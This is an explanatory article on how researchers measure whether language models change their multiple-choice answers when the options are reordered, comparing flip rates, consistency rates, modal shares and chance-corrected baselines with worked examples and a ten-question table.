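# Measuring how much a language model's answers depend on the order of the options: consistency rates, fluctuation rates and chance baselines

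## What does it mean for an answer to depend on the order of the options?

A multiple-choice item consists of a question and a fixed number K of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Researchers test language models, the programs behind chat assistants, on large collections of these items called benchmarks. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has four-option questions from 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the correct option. The score rests on the assumption that the model picks an option for its text and not for its place in the list. This assumption often fails, and a model may pick a different answer when the same options appear in another order.

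*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines order sensitivity as the extent to which a model's predictions or performance vary with the order of the options when that order has no meaning of its own. This excludes items with options such as "all of the above", which makes no sense in second place, or "both A and B", which refers to different answers once the options have moved. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 78 questions with an "all of the above" kind of option in a sample of 1,140 from MMLU. A changed answer after reordering such items is not evidence of order sensitivity, so it is best to leave them out of the evaluation.

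Most of the early research on this subject dates from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the answer key to find the most and least favourable orders of the options. The accuracy of GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT differed between these orders by roughly 13 to 75 percentage points, depending on model and benchmark. A month later, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. Llama-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when every right answer was at A and 41.2% when every right answer was at D.

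Newer models also show the effect. When Hanna and Feng presented the options of each MMLU question in four orders, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once on 20% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%.

### Orderings

An ordering is one arrangement of an item's K options. An item has K! orderings (K factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to K): 2 for two options, 24 for four and 120 for five. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has questions with ten options, which can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Even with four options, testing Hanna and Feng's 1,140 questions in every ordering would take 27,360 queries per model.

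Most studies therefore use a few orderings per question, very often the K rotations of the list, also called the cyclic orderings. Each rotation moves every option one place down and brings the last one to the top. If the options have the numbers 0 to K − 1 in their original order, and the positions have the same numbers from top to bottom, then rotation s puts option j at position

(j + s) mod K,

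where "mod K" means that the count starts again from 0 after K − 1. Over the K rotations every option stands at every position exactly once.

When the options are reordered, the letters stay in place, so the first option in the list is always A and the second is always B. Position and letter therefore coincide, and only the content moves. Content here means the text of an option, wherever it appears in the list.

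Reordering the options can change a model's answer even when the correct option stays in the same position. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, gives an example in which the correct answer, "Mickey Mouse", stays in place while other options swap positions. The model's choice changes from "Mickey Mouse" to "Bugs Bunny", whether or not the options are labeled with letters.

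### Two ways to read an answer

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word, part of a word or a single character), and an evaluator has to turn these probabilities into a choice.

One way to get the model's answer is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the K option letters as the next token. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. This takes one computation per ordering, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that the method assumes the model would give its answer in the first token.

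The other way is to let the model write a reply and then to extract the letter from it, using a fixed rule or a second model. Only this method suits a model that reasons at length before it answers.

The two readings can disagree badly. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared them on four models, asking each for a single letter. The letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the choice in the text on 10.2% of items for Mistral-7b and 56.8% for Gemma-7b. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when measured by first-token probability and 50.8% when measured by the text. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found a severe mismatch between the first token and the written answer in models trained to follow instructions. To show how this can happen, Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first "A" is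 an article, not a choice.

Extracting the answer from text can also introduce errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid letter, and otherwise searches the rest of the reply. Taken literally, this rule would count "Because ..." as a choice of B. On a ten-option question, with letters A to J, it would count "I think the answer is C" as a choice of I.

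These errors matter because a misreading can look like order dependence. Suppose a model begins every reply with the article "A" and then names the same option content under all four rotations. The first-token reading records the letter A four times, although A labels different content each time. Results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this concern. They shuffled the options and measured the spread of each question's answers as an entropy, which is 0 when all answers agree. For Gemma-7b, the entropy was 0.87 when they read the first token and 0.56 when they read the text. For Mistral-7b, whose two readings mostly matched, it was 0.52 with both methods. A figure for order dependence therefore reflects both the model and how its answers are read, and some of the order dependence measured in older first-token studies may come from the reading method.

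### Content, not letter

An item from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, shows why an evaluator has to compare the contents of the answers. The question is "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?", and the right answer is heat. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) gave the question to Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, under the four rotations of the options, and read the answer from the letter probabilities.

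| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Content chosen | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat | not given | not given |
| 1 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

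The model picks the same letter in all four orderings but a different answer each time: heat, electrical, solar and then light. That is as much disagreement as four orderings allow, yet an evaluator who compared only the letters would record perfect agreement. A model that consistently chose the correct answer, heat, would have picked A, B, C and D in turn, and the same evaluator would have recorded complete disagreement.

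To convert the chosen letter to content, the evaluator records each ordering and looks up which text appeared at that letter. Under rotation s, the content at position r is option (r − s) mod K. A model that always answers A has r = 0 in every rotation, so it chooses options 0, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, as in the table.

The probabilities show something the choices alone don't: in each of the last three rows, the model splits nearly all its probability between heat and whichever option is at A. The two figures sum to 1 to two decimals, which leaves almost nothing for the other two options. "Light" gets 0.68 at A and practically nothing at C or D. The option at A beats heat by a moderate margin each time. A test that used only the original order would have marked the item correct.

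### What a change proves without an answer key

The answer key isn't needed to see that Phi-3-mini made mistakes on the radiator item. Reordering the options doesn't change which content is right. If exactly one option is right, a model that picks different contents under two orderings must be wrong at least once. Phi-3-mini picked four different contents, so at least three of its answers were wrong. The same check therefore works on new questions whose answers nobody has verified yet.

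Treating a changed answer as a fault in the model assumes that the item has a single right answer, and some real items don't. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka quote a question on what most items in retail stores are "even when they are on sale". GPT-4 and InstructGPT both gave inconsistent answers to it, with "overpriced" and "expensive" as the leading candidates. A switch between those two may reflect a loosely written item as much as a fault in the model. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report that, for over 94% of the questions on which order mattered, the models answered yes when asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. They take this as a sign that the models were uncertain. It would be stronger evidence alongside the same figure for questions on which the answer did not change.

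Agreement across orderings does not show that an answer is right. A program that ignores the question and picks the option that comes first alphabetically would choose "electrical" on the radiator item under all 24 orderings, and it would be wrong every time. A language model can also be consistently wrong, for instance when it reproduces a common misconception. Ok and colleagues call an item stable-wrong when the model picks the same wrong option under every ordering tested. Comparing answers across orderings cannot distinguish such an item from one the model gets right.

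### Where a changed answer can come from

Some changes in a model's answers have nothing to do with the order of the options. A chat model usually draws each next token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can turn off this random sampling by always taking the most probable token. Commercial models reached over the internet can still answer a repeated prompt differently. Ok and colleagues tested three such models twice with the options in the same order, and found that two of them changed their answers about as often as they did when the options were reordered. Without the repeated test, an evaluator might have attributed all the changes after reordering to the new order.

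Other changes come from the order and recur whenever the evaluator repeats the same orderings, but they have no common direction. The answer moves up the list on some questions and down on others, and over many questions these movements cancel. A third kind of change has a common direction, because the model tends to choose certain positions or letters.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) illustrates the difference between these last two cases. The system tested chose between two statements, and the evaluators presented each pair in both orders. Swapping the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Little of this was due to chance, because identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. In the first study, the system favoured whichever statement came second by about 0.036 on the probability scale, while in the other the lean was only 0.003. The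 two rates alone would not have revealed this difference.

A model can also strongly prefer one position while showing almost no random variation in its answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examines language models as judges that compare other models' answers. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, had the highest repeatability of those tested (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and was also among those with the strongest position bias. A judge that always picks the answer shown first would be perfectly repeatable, so high repeatability is not evidence that order doesn't matter.

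Phi-3-mini's four answers to the radiator question are all A. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Ok and colleagues read the answers directly from the probabilities and assume that a second reading under the same ordering would give the same result. The answers suggest a preference for A, but a single question cannot show how general that preference is. Phi-3-mini might lean towards A on most questions it finds difficult, or towards A on this question and D on the next. Only its answers to many other questions can show which is the case.

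## Which statistics count changed answers, and what does each one count?

Phi-3-mini gave four different answers to the radiator question under four orderings. On most order-dependent questions, a model's answers vary less. It may choose one option three times and another once, and it isn't obvious how much the one different answer should count. Researchers have counted such changes in at least five ways, which give widely different numbers for the same answers.

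### The ten-question table

To illustrate how the statistics differ, the ten-question table lists an imaginary model's answers to ten four-option questions, each asked under the four rotations. As before, the numbers 0 to 3 stand for the option contents in their original order, and the rotation determines which letter each content appears under.

| Question | Correct content | Rotation 0 | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Letters chosen | Right answers |
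|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B, C, D, A | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | C, D, A, B | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | D, A, B, C | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | D, A, B, C | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | C, D, A, B | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, A, A, A | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A, B, C, A | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | A, B, A, B | 2 |
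| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | B, C, B, A | 3 |

The model keeps its answer on questions 1 to 6. It is right on questions 1 to 5 and stable-wrong on question 6, where it always chooses content 2 although content 1 is correct. Its answer changes on questions 7 to 10. On question 7, as on the radiator question, it chooses the letter A all four times, which is a different content each time.

Across all four rotations, 29 of the 40 answers are right, so the accuracy is 0.725. An ordinary benchmark run would use only the original order, rotation 0, and give an accuracy of 0.80.

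### Comparing two orderings

The cheapest test presents each question twice. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, call the share of questions on which the two results differ the fluctuation rate. If N is the number of questions and z(s) is the content that the model chooses under ordering s, then for two orderings s and t

fluctuation rate = (number of questions with z(s) ≠ z(t)) / N.

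Wei and colleagues always compare the original order with its reversal, but they reverse three different things. In their "token" setting, they reverse the letters and leave the contents in place, so the first option is labelled D. In the "order" setting, they reverse the whole list, keeping each letter with its content. In the "both" setting, they reverse the contents and leave the letters in place. Most other researchers use "reordering the options" to mean this last setting, so only the paper's "both" fluctuation rates are comparable with theirs.

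The reversal of a four-option list, DCBA, isn't one of the four rotations, so the ten-question table doesn't contain it. Ok and colleagues' data also lacked the reversed order, so they adapted the fluctuation rate to compare rotation 0 with the rotation halfway round the cycle, which for four options is rotation 2, or CDAB. In the ten-question table, the answers under rotations 0 and 2 differ on questions 7, 9 and 10, so the adapted rate is 3/10 = 0.30. Question 8 doesn't count, because its one deviating answer comes under rotation 3.

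The fluctuation rate depends on which two orderings the evaluator picks. Between rotations 0 and 1, only the answer to question 7 changes, so the rate is 0.10. Each of the other five pairs of rotations gives 0.30.

### Using all the answers

With more than two orderings there are several ways to turn a question's answers into one number. Ok and colleagues ask only whether they are all the same:

flip rate = (number of questions with at least two different contents among their answers) / N.

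The model's answers change on questions 7 to 10, so the flip rate is 4/10 = 0.40. Each question counts equally, whether one answer differs from the rest or all of them differ. The flip rate therefore estimates the share of questions on which the model's answer would change under at least one of the tested orderings. Adding orderings can raise the flip rate but cannot lower it, because a question remains counted once its answer has changed.

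Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, a robustness test suite from Nvidia, compare answers two at a time. If each question has m answers, these form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and

consistency rate = average over questions of (number of agreeing pairs) / (m(m − 1)/2).

Four answers make six pairs. On each of questions 1 to 6, all six pairs agree, which gives 36 agreeing pairs. Question 7 has none. On question 8, the three "0" answers form three agreeing pairs. On question 9, the two "0" answers form one and the two "2" answers form another. Question 10 has three. The total is 36 + 0 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 44 agreeing pairs out of 60, so the consistency rate is 0.733. This is the probability that the model's two answers agree when a question and then two of its four orderings are picked at random.

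The formula printed in *SCORE* is less clear than this. Read literally, its sum over every answer i and every other answer j includes each pair twice, as (1, 2) and as (2, 1), while the denominator includes each pair once. A perfectly consistent model would then score 2, and the model in the ten-question table would score 1.467. Nalbandyan and colleagues explain that a rate of 70% means that 70% of all pairs are the same, which requires counting each pair once. Restricting the sum to pairs with i < j, or dividing by m(m − 1) instead, corrects the double counting.

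A third approach is to find the content that the model chooses most often and to measure how many of its answers fall on it:

modal share = average over questions of (number of answers on the most frequent content) / m.

Questions 1 to 6 contribute 1 each. Question 7 contributes 1/4, questions 8 and 10 contribute 3/4 each, and question 9 contributes 2/4, since its two contents are tied for most frequent. The sum is 8.25, so the modal share over the ten questions is 0.825. This is also a probability, the chance that a randomly chosen answer matches the most frequent answer to its question.

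Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group from Zheng and colleagues (2023), use the modal share in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* to evaluate a training method that rewards models for keeping their answer when the options are reordered. They present every four-option question in all 24 orderings, count how often the model gives its most frequent answer (by content), and divide by 24. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, use the same fraction for a wider range of prompt changes, including paraphrases and spelling mistakes.

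### The sensitivity gap

Unlike these four statistics, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's sensitivity gap requires an answer key. They define it in words, as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy that an experimenter who knows the right answers can produce by reordering the options. The natural reading is that the experimenter may choose a different ordering for each question. The highest accuracy is then the share of questions the model gets right under at least one ordering, and the lowest is the share it gets right under all of them.

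In the ten-question table, the model is right at least once on nine questions and every time on five, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. In a real test, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on CSQA, a benchmark of five-option commonsense questions, with the options in their original order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka could lower this score to 71.7% or raise it to 94.6% by reordering the options, a gap of 22.9 points.

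A gap like this is much wider than the difference an evaluator would see between two ordinary runs of a benchmark. If all ten questions share one rotation, the accuracies are 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, a spread of only 0.10. The spread of 0.40 comes from using the answer key to choose an order for each question separately. It is a worst case and does not measure the uncertainty of a published score.

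Later in the same paper, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe the sensitivity gap as the instances where reordering changes the prediction. That would make it a flip rate, but a flip rate also counts questions on which the model only switches between wrong options, and the gap does not. The two are equal in the ten-question table only because the model is right at least once on each of the four questions where its answer changes. If the correct answer to question 8 were content 3, which the model never chooses, the model's answers would still change and the flip rate would stay at 0.40. But no ordering would produce a right answer to that question, so the highest accuracy would fall to 0.80 and the gap to 0.30.

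### Why one set of answers gives such different numbers

The statistics are easier to compare when all of them measure disagreement, as the flip rate and the fluctuation rate already do. One minus the consistency rate is the share of pairs that disagree, and one minus the modal share is the share of answers whose content differs from the most frequent content. For the 40 answers in the ten-question table, the flip rate is 0.40, the fluctuation rate is 0.30, one minus the consistency rate is 0.267, and one minus the modal share is 0.175.

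They differ in how much weight they give to a partial change. Four answers to one question can form only five patterns:

| Pattern of the four answers | Questions with this pattern | Contribution to the flip rate | Share of pairs that disagree | Share of answers off the most frequent content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three and one | 8, 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two and two | 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
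| Two, one and one | none | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| All different | 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The flip rate is the same for the last four rows. The modal share separates most of them, but it gives the same value to a model that splits its answers evenly between two options (0, 0, 1, 1) and to one that spreads them over three (0, 0, 1, 2). Only the share of disagreeing pairs has a different value for every pattern. This is an argument for the consistency rate, but averaging over questions removes part of the advantage, because one question with four different answers lowers the consistency rate exactly as much as two questions with a single deviating answer each.

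The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that two models answer ten questions, each asked with the options in four different orders. Model X gives four different answers on two questions and never changes its answer on the other eight. Model Y departs from its usual answer once on each of three questions and never changes its answer on the other seven. X has the lower flip rate, 0.20 against 0.30, but Y has the higher consistency rate, 0.85 against 0.80, and the higher modal share, 0.925 against 0.85. Which model is steadier depends on whether one cares about how many questions the order affects or how often the answers disagree.

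Reversals of this kind may be uncommon in practice. Ok and colleagues computed the flip rate, their version of the fluctuation rate, and the average disagreement between pairs of orderings for 41 models on up to 12 benchmarks each. All three statistics tracked the models' accuracy almost equally closely, so they are unlikely to have ranked the models very differently. Their values still differ by a factor of more than two in the ten-question table, so it is never safe to compare a flip rate from one paper with a modal share from another.

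### What always holds between them

Some relations follow from the definitions alone and hold for any model. Let each question have m answers, one for each ordering tested. Then

1 − flip rate ≤ consistency rate ≤ modal share ≤ 1 − (flip rate)/m.

For the ten-question table this reads 0.60 ≤ 0.733 ≤ 0.825 ≤ 0.90.

On the left, all pairs agree on a question whose answer never changes, so these questions alone contribute one minus the flip rate to the consistency rate. Any agreement on the other questions adds to it. On the right, a question whose answer changes has at least one answer whose content differs from the most frequent one, so it loses at least 1/m.

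The middle inequality takes one more step to prove. Suppose the most frequent content appears in M of a question's m answers, and we draw two of those answers at random without replacement. Whichever answer we draw first, at most M − 1 of the remaining m − 1 answers have the same content. The chance that the two agree is therefore at most (M − 1)/(m − 1), which is never more than M/m, the question's modal share.

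There is also an upper limit on the consistency rate. If the answer to a question changes at all, the least disagreement occurs when a single answer stands against m − 1 others, and then m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs disagree. That is a share of 2/m. It follows that

consistency rate ≤ 1 − 2 × (flip rate)/m.

Readers can use these limits to convert roughly between papers. A flip rate of 0.40 over four orderings means that the consistency rate is between 0.60 and 0.80 and the modal share is between 0.70 and 0.90. Over 24 orderings, the same flip rate means that the consistency rate is between 0.69 and 0.97. The lower limit is above 0.60 because 24 answers cannot all differ when there are only four contents, and even if six answers fall on each content, 60 of the 276 pairs agree. The range is wider than for four orderings, so the conversion is less informative. With only two orderings, the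 conversion is exact because each question has a single pair of answers. The consistency rate is one minus the flip rate, and the modal share is one minus half the flip rate.

The fluctuation rate is the share of questions whose answer differs between two orderings. If both orderings belong to the set, each of these questions also counts towards the flip rate, so no fluctuation rate within the set can exceed the flip rate. The average of the fluctuation rates over all pairs of orderings equals one minus the consistency rate. In the ten-question table, one of the six fluctuation rates is 0.10 and the other five are 0.30, so the average is 0.267.

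Published numbers can depend on which set of option orders is tested. Ok and colleagues point out that a model can keep its choice under every rotation and still change it under the reversal. Wei and colleagues' fluctuation rate may therefore be higher than a flip rate over the rotations, even for the same model on the same questions.

### Changes that accuracy doesn't reveal

Many of these changes don't show up in accuracy. In the ten-question table, the model's accuracy is 0.70 under both rotation 1 and rotation 2, but its answer changes on three questions. On question 7 it moves from content 3 to content 2, both of which are wrong. On question 9 it moves from a wrong content to the right one, and on question 10 from the right content to a wrong one, so the gain and the loss cancel.

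Nalbandyan and colleagues make the same point about switches between incorrect options, and give it as a reason to report a consistency rate alongside accuracy. They argue that if two models have similar accuracy, the one that repeats its mistakes is "arguably preferable". One possible reason is that its errors are predictable, but an evaluator without an answer key cannot detect repeated mistakes by reordering the options.

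If accuracy differs by 10 points between two orderings, the model must have changed its answer on at least 10% of the questions, because a question with an unchanged answer is right both times or wrong both times. Ok and colleagues state this limit for the flip rate. The same reasoning gives the tighter limit that two accuracies differ by no more than the fluctuation rate between the same two orderings. Rotations 0 and 2 have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, a difference of 0.10, which is well below their fluctuation rate of 0.30.

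When questions have only two options, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same only if equal numbers of answers change in each direction.

### Letters or contents

All the values above come from comparing the contents of the chosen options. Published descriptions don't always say that the researchers did the same, and the wording in *SCORE* suggests that they compared letters. Nalbandyan and colleagues write that they extract the "choice letter" from each reply and check whether two predictions are equal. This is harmless in two of their tests, which change the wording of the prompt or the random seed, because the options stay in the same order. But their test of option order places the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, and so on, so comparing letters would give a model that was always right a consistency rate of 0.

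On the ten-question table, comparing letters lowers the consistency rate from 0.733 to 10/60 = 0.167. The letters on questions 1 to 6 never repeat, so none of their 36 pairs agree. Question 7, with its four As, contributes six agreeing pairs, and questions 8, 9 and 10 contribute one, two and one. Most of the agreeing pairs therefore come from question 7, where the model is least consistent.

The published results suggest that Nalbandyan and colleagues compared the contents of the chosen options, not their letters. If the correct option has a different letter in each ordering, two answers can share a letter only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of pairs with matching letters can be at most twice the error rate. For Llama-3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, they report accuracies of 70.5% to 75% on MMLU-Pro, depending on the order. The error rate is therefore at most 29.5%,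 so at most 59% of pairs could have matching letters. But the model's consistency rate was above 76%, the rate for a smaller Llama model. The calculation is approximate because they average MMLU-Pro accuracy over subject categories, but a difference of 17 points is too large for that to explain. This evidence is still indirect, so anyone who wants to report a consistency rate from their public code should first check that the option-order test converts letters into contents before comparing them.

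A similar check shows that Wei and colleagues compared the contents of the chosen options, not their letters, although their definition mentions only differing "outcomes". In the "both" setting, PaLM 2, an older Google model, had an average accuracy of 86.4% on the four-option benchmark OpenBookQA, so it must have been right in both orders on at least 72.8% of the questions. Reversing four options moves each one to a new letter, so comparing letters would have given a fluctuation rate of at least 72.8%, but the reported rate is 9.24%.

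The results from Kamal and colleagues are harder to judge. In some prompts they replaced the letters A to D with numerals or other symbols, and they explain how they converted the replies back. They describe no such conversion from letters to contents for prompts with shuffled options. On questions with a right answer, they report a mean modal share of 0.485 for shuffled options and 0.827 for replaced symbols, and they conclude that option order is the strongest source of instability. The 0.485 may reflect real sensitivity to order, but counting letters instead of contents would also give a low value for a model whose choices are stable. In the ten-question table, counting letters lowers the modal share from 0.825 to 0.40. Until the conversion is confirmed, the 0.485 is weak evidence about order sensitivity.

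Zheng, Yuan and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that consistency has to refer to the selected content and giving the rule that converts each letter.

### One name for several statistics

"Consistency" means something different in almost every one of these papers. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use it for two statistics in the same paper. On four-option questions, it is the modal share over 24 orderings. When the model judges which of two replies is better, consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. A judge that reversed its verdict every time would score 0 on the second statistic, but its modal share would be 0.5. The two statistics therefore have different minimums and shouldn't be averaged together.

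*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) introduces a "Consistency Index" based on the difference between the ordinary benchmark score and a stricter accuracy. The stricter accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every altered version, which can have new wrong options as well as a new order.

Applied to the ten-question table, these definitions give the following values:

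| Name | Source | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | Nalbandyan and colleagues | Share of agreeing pairs | 0.733 |
| Consistency, four options | Zheng, Yuan and colleagues | Modal share | 0.825 |
| Consistency, two orders | Zheng, Yuan and colleagues | One minus the fluctuation rate (here rotations 0 and 2) | 0.70 |
| Consistency ratio | Kamal and colleagues | Modal share | 0.825 |
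| Gap behind the Consistency Index | *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* | Accuracy in the original order minus share right every time | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |

Some researchers combine agreement and correctness in one score, and these scores also differ in ways their names don't show. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) treats reordering as a repeated measurement that should give the same result. According to Ok and colleagues, it counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one. With rotations 0 and 2, the model in the ten-question table meets this condition on questions 1 to 5 and 8, so it scores 0.60.

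Zheng, Yuan and colleagues apply the same strict rule to judgments between two replies and call the result "Consistent Accuracy". For four-option questions, the name refers to a majority vote, where a question counts as correct if the content the model chooses most often is the right answer. On the ten-question table, the vote is right on questions 1 to 5, 8 and 10, and tied on questions 7 and 9. The score is therefore between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how the evaluator breaks the ties. Requiring a right answer under all four rotations would give a score of 0.50.

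## How often would a guessing model agree with itself, and how is that subtracted?

A model that is only guessing will still sometimes give the same answer twice, and with two options it will do so half the time. The ten-question table's consistency rate of 0.733 is therefore hard to interpret without the chance baseline, which is what a guessing model would score on the same questions. This baseline depends on the statistic, the number of options and sometimes the number of orderings.

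### Uniform guessing

The simplest guessing model picks each of the K contents with equal probability, independently each time. Its second pick matches its first with probability 1/K, so its expected consistency rate is 1/K. Its expected fluctuation rate is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.50 for two options, 0.75 for four and 0.90 for ten. The result is the same if the model guesses letters instead of contents, because each letter holds exactly one content.

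For the flip rate, a question counts as unchanged only if all the later answers match the first. With m orderings there are m − 1 later answers, so

expected flip rate = 1 − K^(1 − m).

With four options and four orderings, a guessing model has a probability of 1 − 1/64 = 0.984 of changing its answer to a question at least once.

The modal share has no such short formula, but with four options and four orderings we can count the cases. Four guesses have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely outcomes.

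| Pattern of the four answers | Number of outcomes | Modal share |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 1.00 |
| Three and one | 48 | 0.75 |
| Two and two | 36 | 0.50 |
| Two, one and one | 144 | 0.50 |
| All different | 24 | 0.25 |

Uniform guessing gives an average modal share of 136/256 = 0.53 over the 256 outcomes, although that figure may look like the score of a model that has a usual answer and gives it just over half the time.

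The next table gives the baselines for three common numbers of options. Each baseline assumes that the number of orderings equals the number of options, as in a full set of rotations.

| Statistic | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fluctuation rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Flip rate | 0.50 | 0.984 | above 0.999 |
| Modal share | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

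The baselines for the flip rate and the modal share also change with the number of orderings. A guessing model's expected modal share falls from 0.53 to 0.36 when all 24 orderings of four options are used. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use the name "consistency" for two statistics with different baselines. A guessing model would score 0.36 on the one for four-option questions and 0.50 on the one for pairs of replies, so the same score is further above chance on the four-option questions.

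Other agreement statistics have the same problem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, ranks the models once under each variant of a prompt and measures how well the rankings agree. For random rankings, the expected value of its statistic is one divided by the number of variants, which is 0.50 for two variants and 0.14 for seven. *GYROval* therefore simulates 20,000 sets of random rankings for each case and compares the real value with the simulated ones. A similar simulation works for the modal share when there are too many outcomes to count by hand.

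### Why raw rates from different benchmarks can't be compared

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a benchmark and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its consistency rate is 0.60 + 0.40/K, where K is the number of options per question. That is 0.80 with two options, 0.70 with four and 0.64 with ten. Its flip rate over the rotations is 0.20, 0.39 and 0.40 for the same numbers of options. The model appears less consistent as the number of options grows, even though it knows the same share of the answers.

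The 12 benchmarks that Ok and colleagues use fall into these three cases. PIQA and WinoGrande have two options, MMLU-Pro has ten and the other nine have four. A flip rate of 0.45 would be almost as bad as guessing on PIQA but less than half the guessing value on MMLU-Pro.

### Subtracting the baseline

The usual remedy is to rescale the statistic so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

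chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is how far the model's agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. When the chance agreement is fixed at 1/K, statisticians call the result Bennett's S. For the ten-question table, S is (0.733 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.644.

If a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly, the correction recovers the share of questions it knows. In the example above, 0.80 with two options, 0.70 with four and 0.64 with ten all become 0.60. The 0.644 in the ten-question table means that the model's answers agree as often as those of a model that knows 64.4% of the answers and guesses the rest. The model may not actually know 64.4% of them, because real models don't always either know or guess.

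The same formula works for the other statistics once we write them as agreement:

| Statistic | Value in the ten-question table | Guessing baseline | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | 0.733 | 0.25 | 0.644 |
| One minus the flip rate | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.594 |
| One minus the fluctuation rate (rotations 0 and 2) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Modal share | 0.825 | 0.53 | 0.627 |

The raw values range from 0.60 to 0.825, but the corrected values range only from 0.59 to 0.64. Much of the raw spread came from differences in the statistics' baselines. The rest comes from how each statistic weights partial changes.

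Correcting with a fixed baseline cannot change how models rank on one benchmark, because it applies the same linear rescaling to all of them. Models X and Y from the previous section still swap places depending on the statistic. The correction is useful for comparing scores across benchmarks and for seeing how close a score is to guessing.

Some researchers describe corrected values with verbal labels. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks such as counting characters, lists a widely used scale on which 0.60 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. The corrected value for the ten-question table falls in that range even though the model changes its answer on four questions out of ten, so the number is more informative than the label.

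### A model that always picks the same letter

Uniform guessing isn't the only way to answer without knowing anything. A model that always answers A, as Phi-3-mini did on the radiator question, has a consistency rate of 0 over the rotations, so its corrected value is

(0 − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) = −1/(K − 1).

This is −1 for two options, −1/3 for four and −1/9 for ten, so the correction makes the behaviour easiest to see when there are few options.

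A milder preference has a milder effect. Suppose a model draws a letter at random each time, but favours some letters over others. Under two different rotations, any given content appears at two different letters, so the model can repeat a content only by drawing two different letters. The more it favours one letter, the less often this happens. If p(A), p(B) and so on are the probabilities of the letters, and Q is the sum of their squares, then the expected consistency rate over the rotations is

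(1 − Q) / (K − 1).

For uniform guessing, Q is 1/K, and the formula gives 1/K as before. If a model picks A 40% of the time and each of the other three letters 20% of the time, the expected rate is 0.24, just below the 0.25 for uniform guessing. If it picks A 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the expected rate falls to 0.16.

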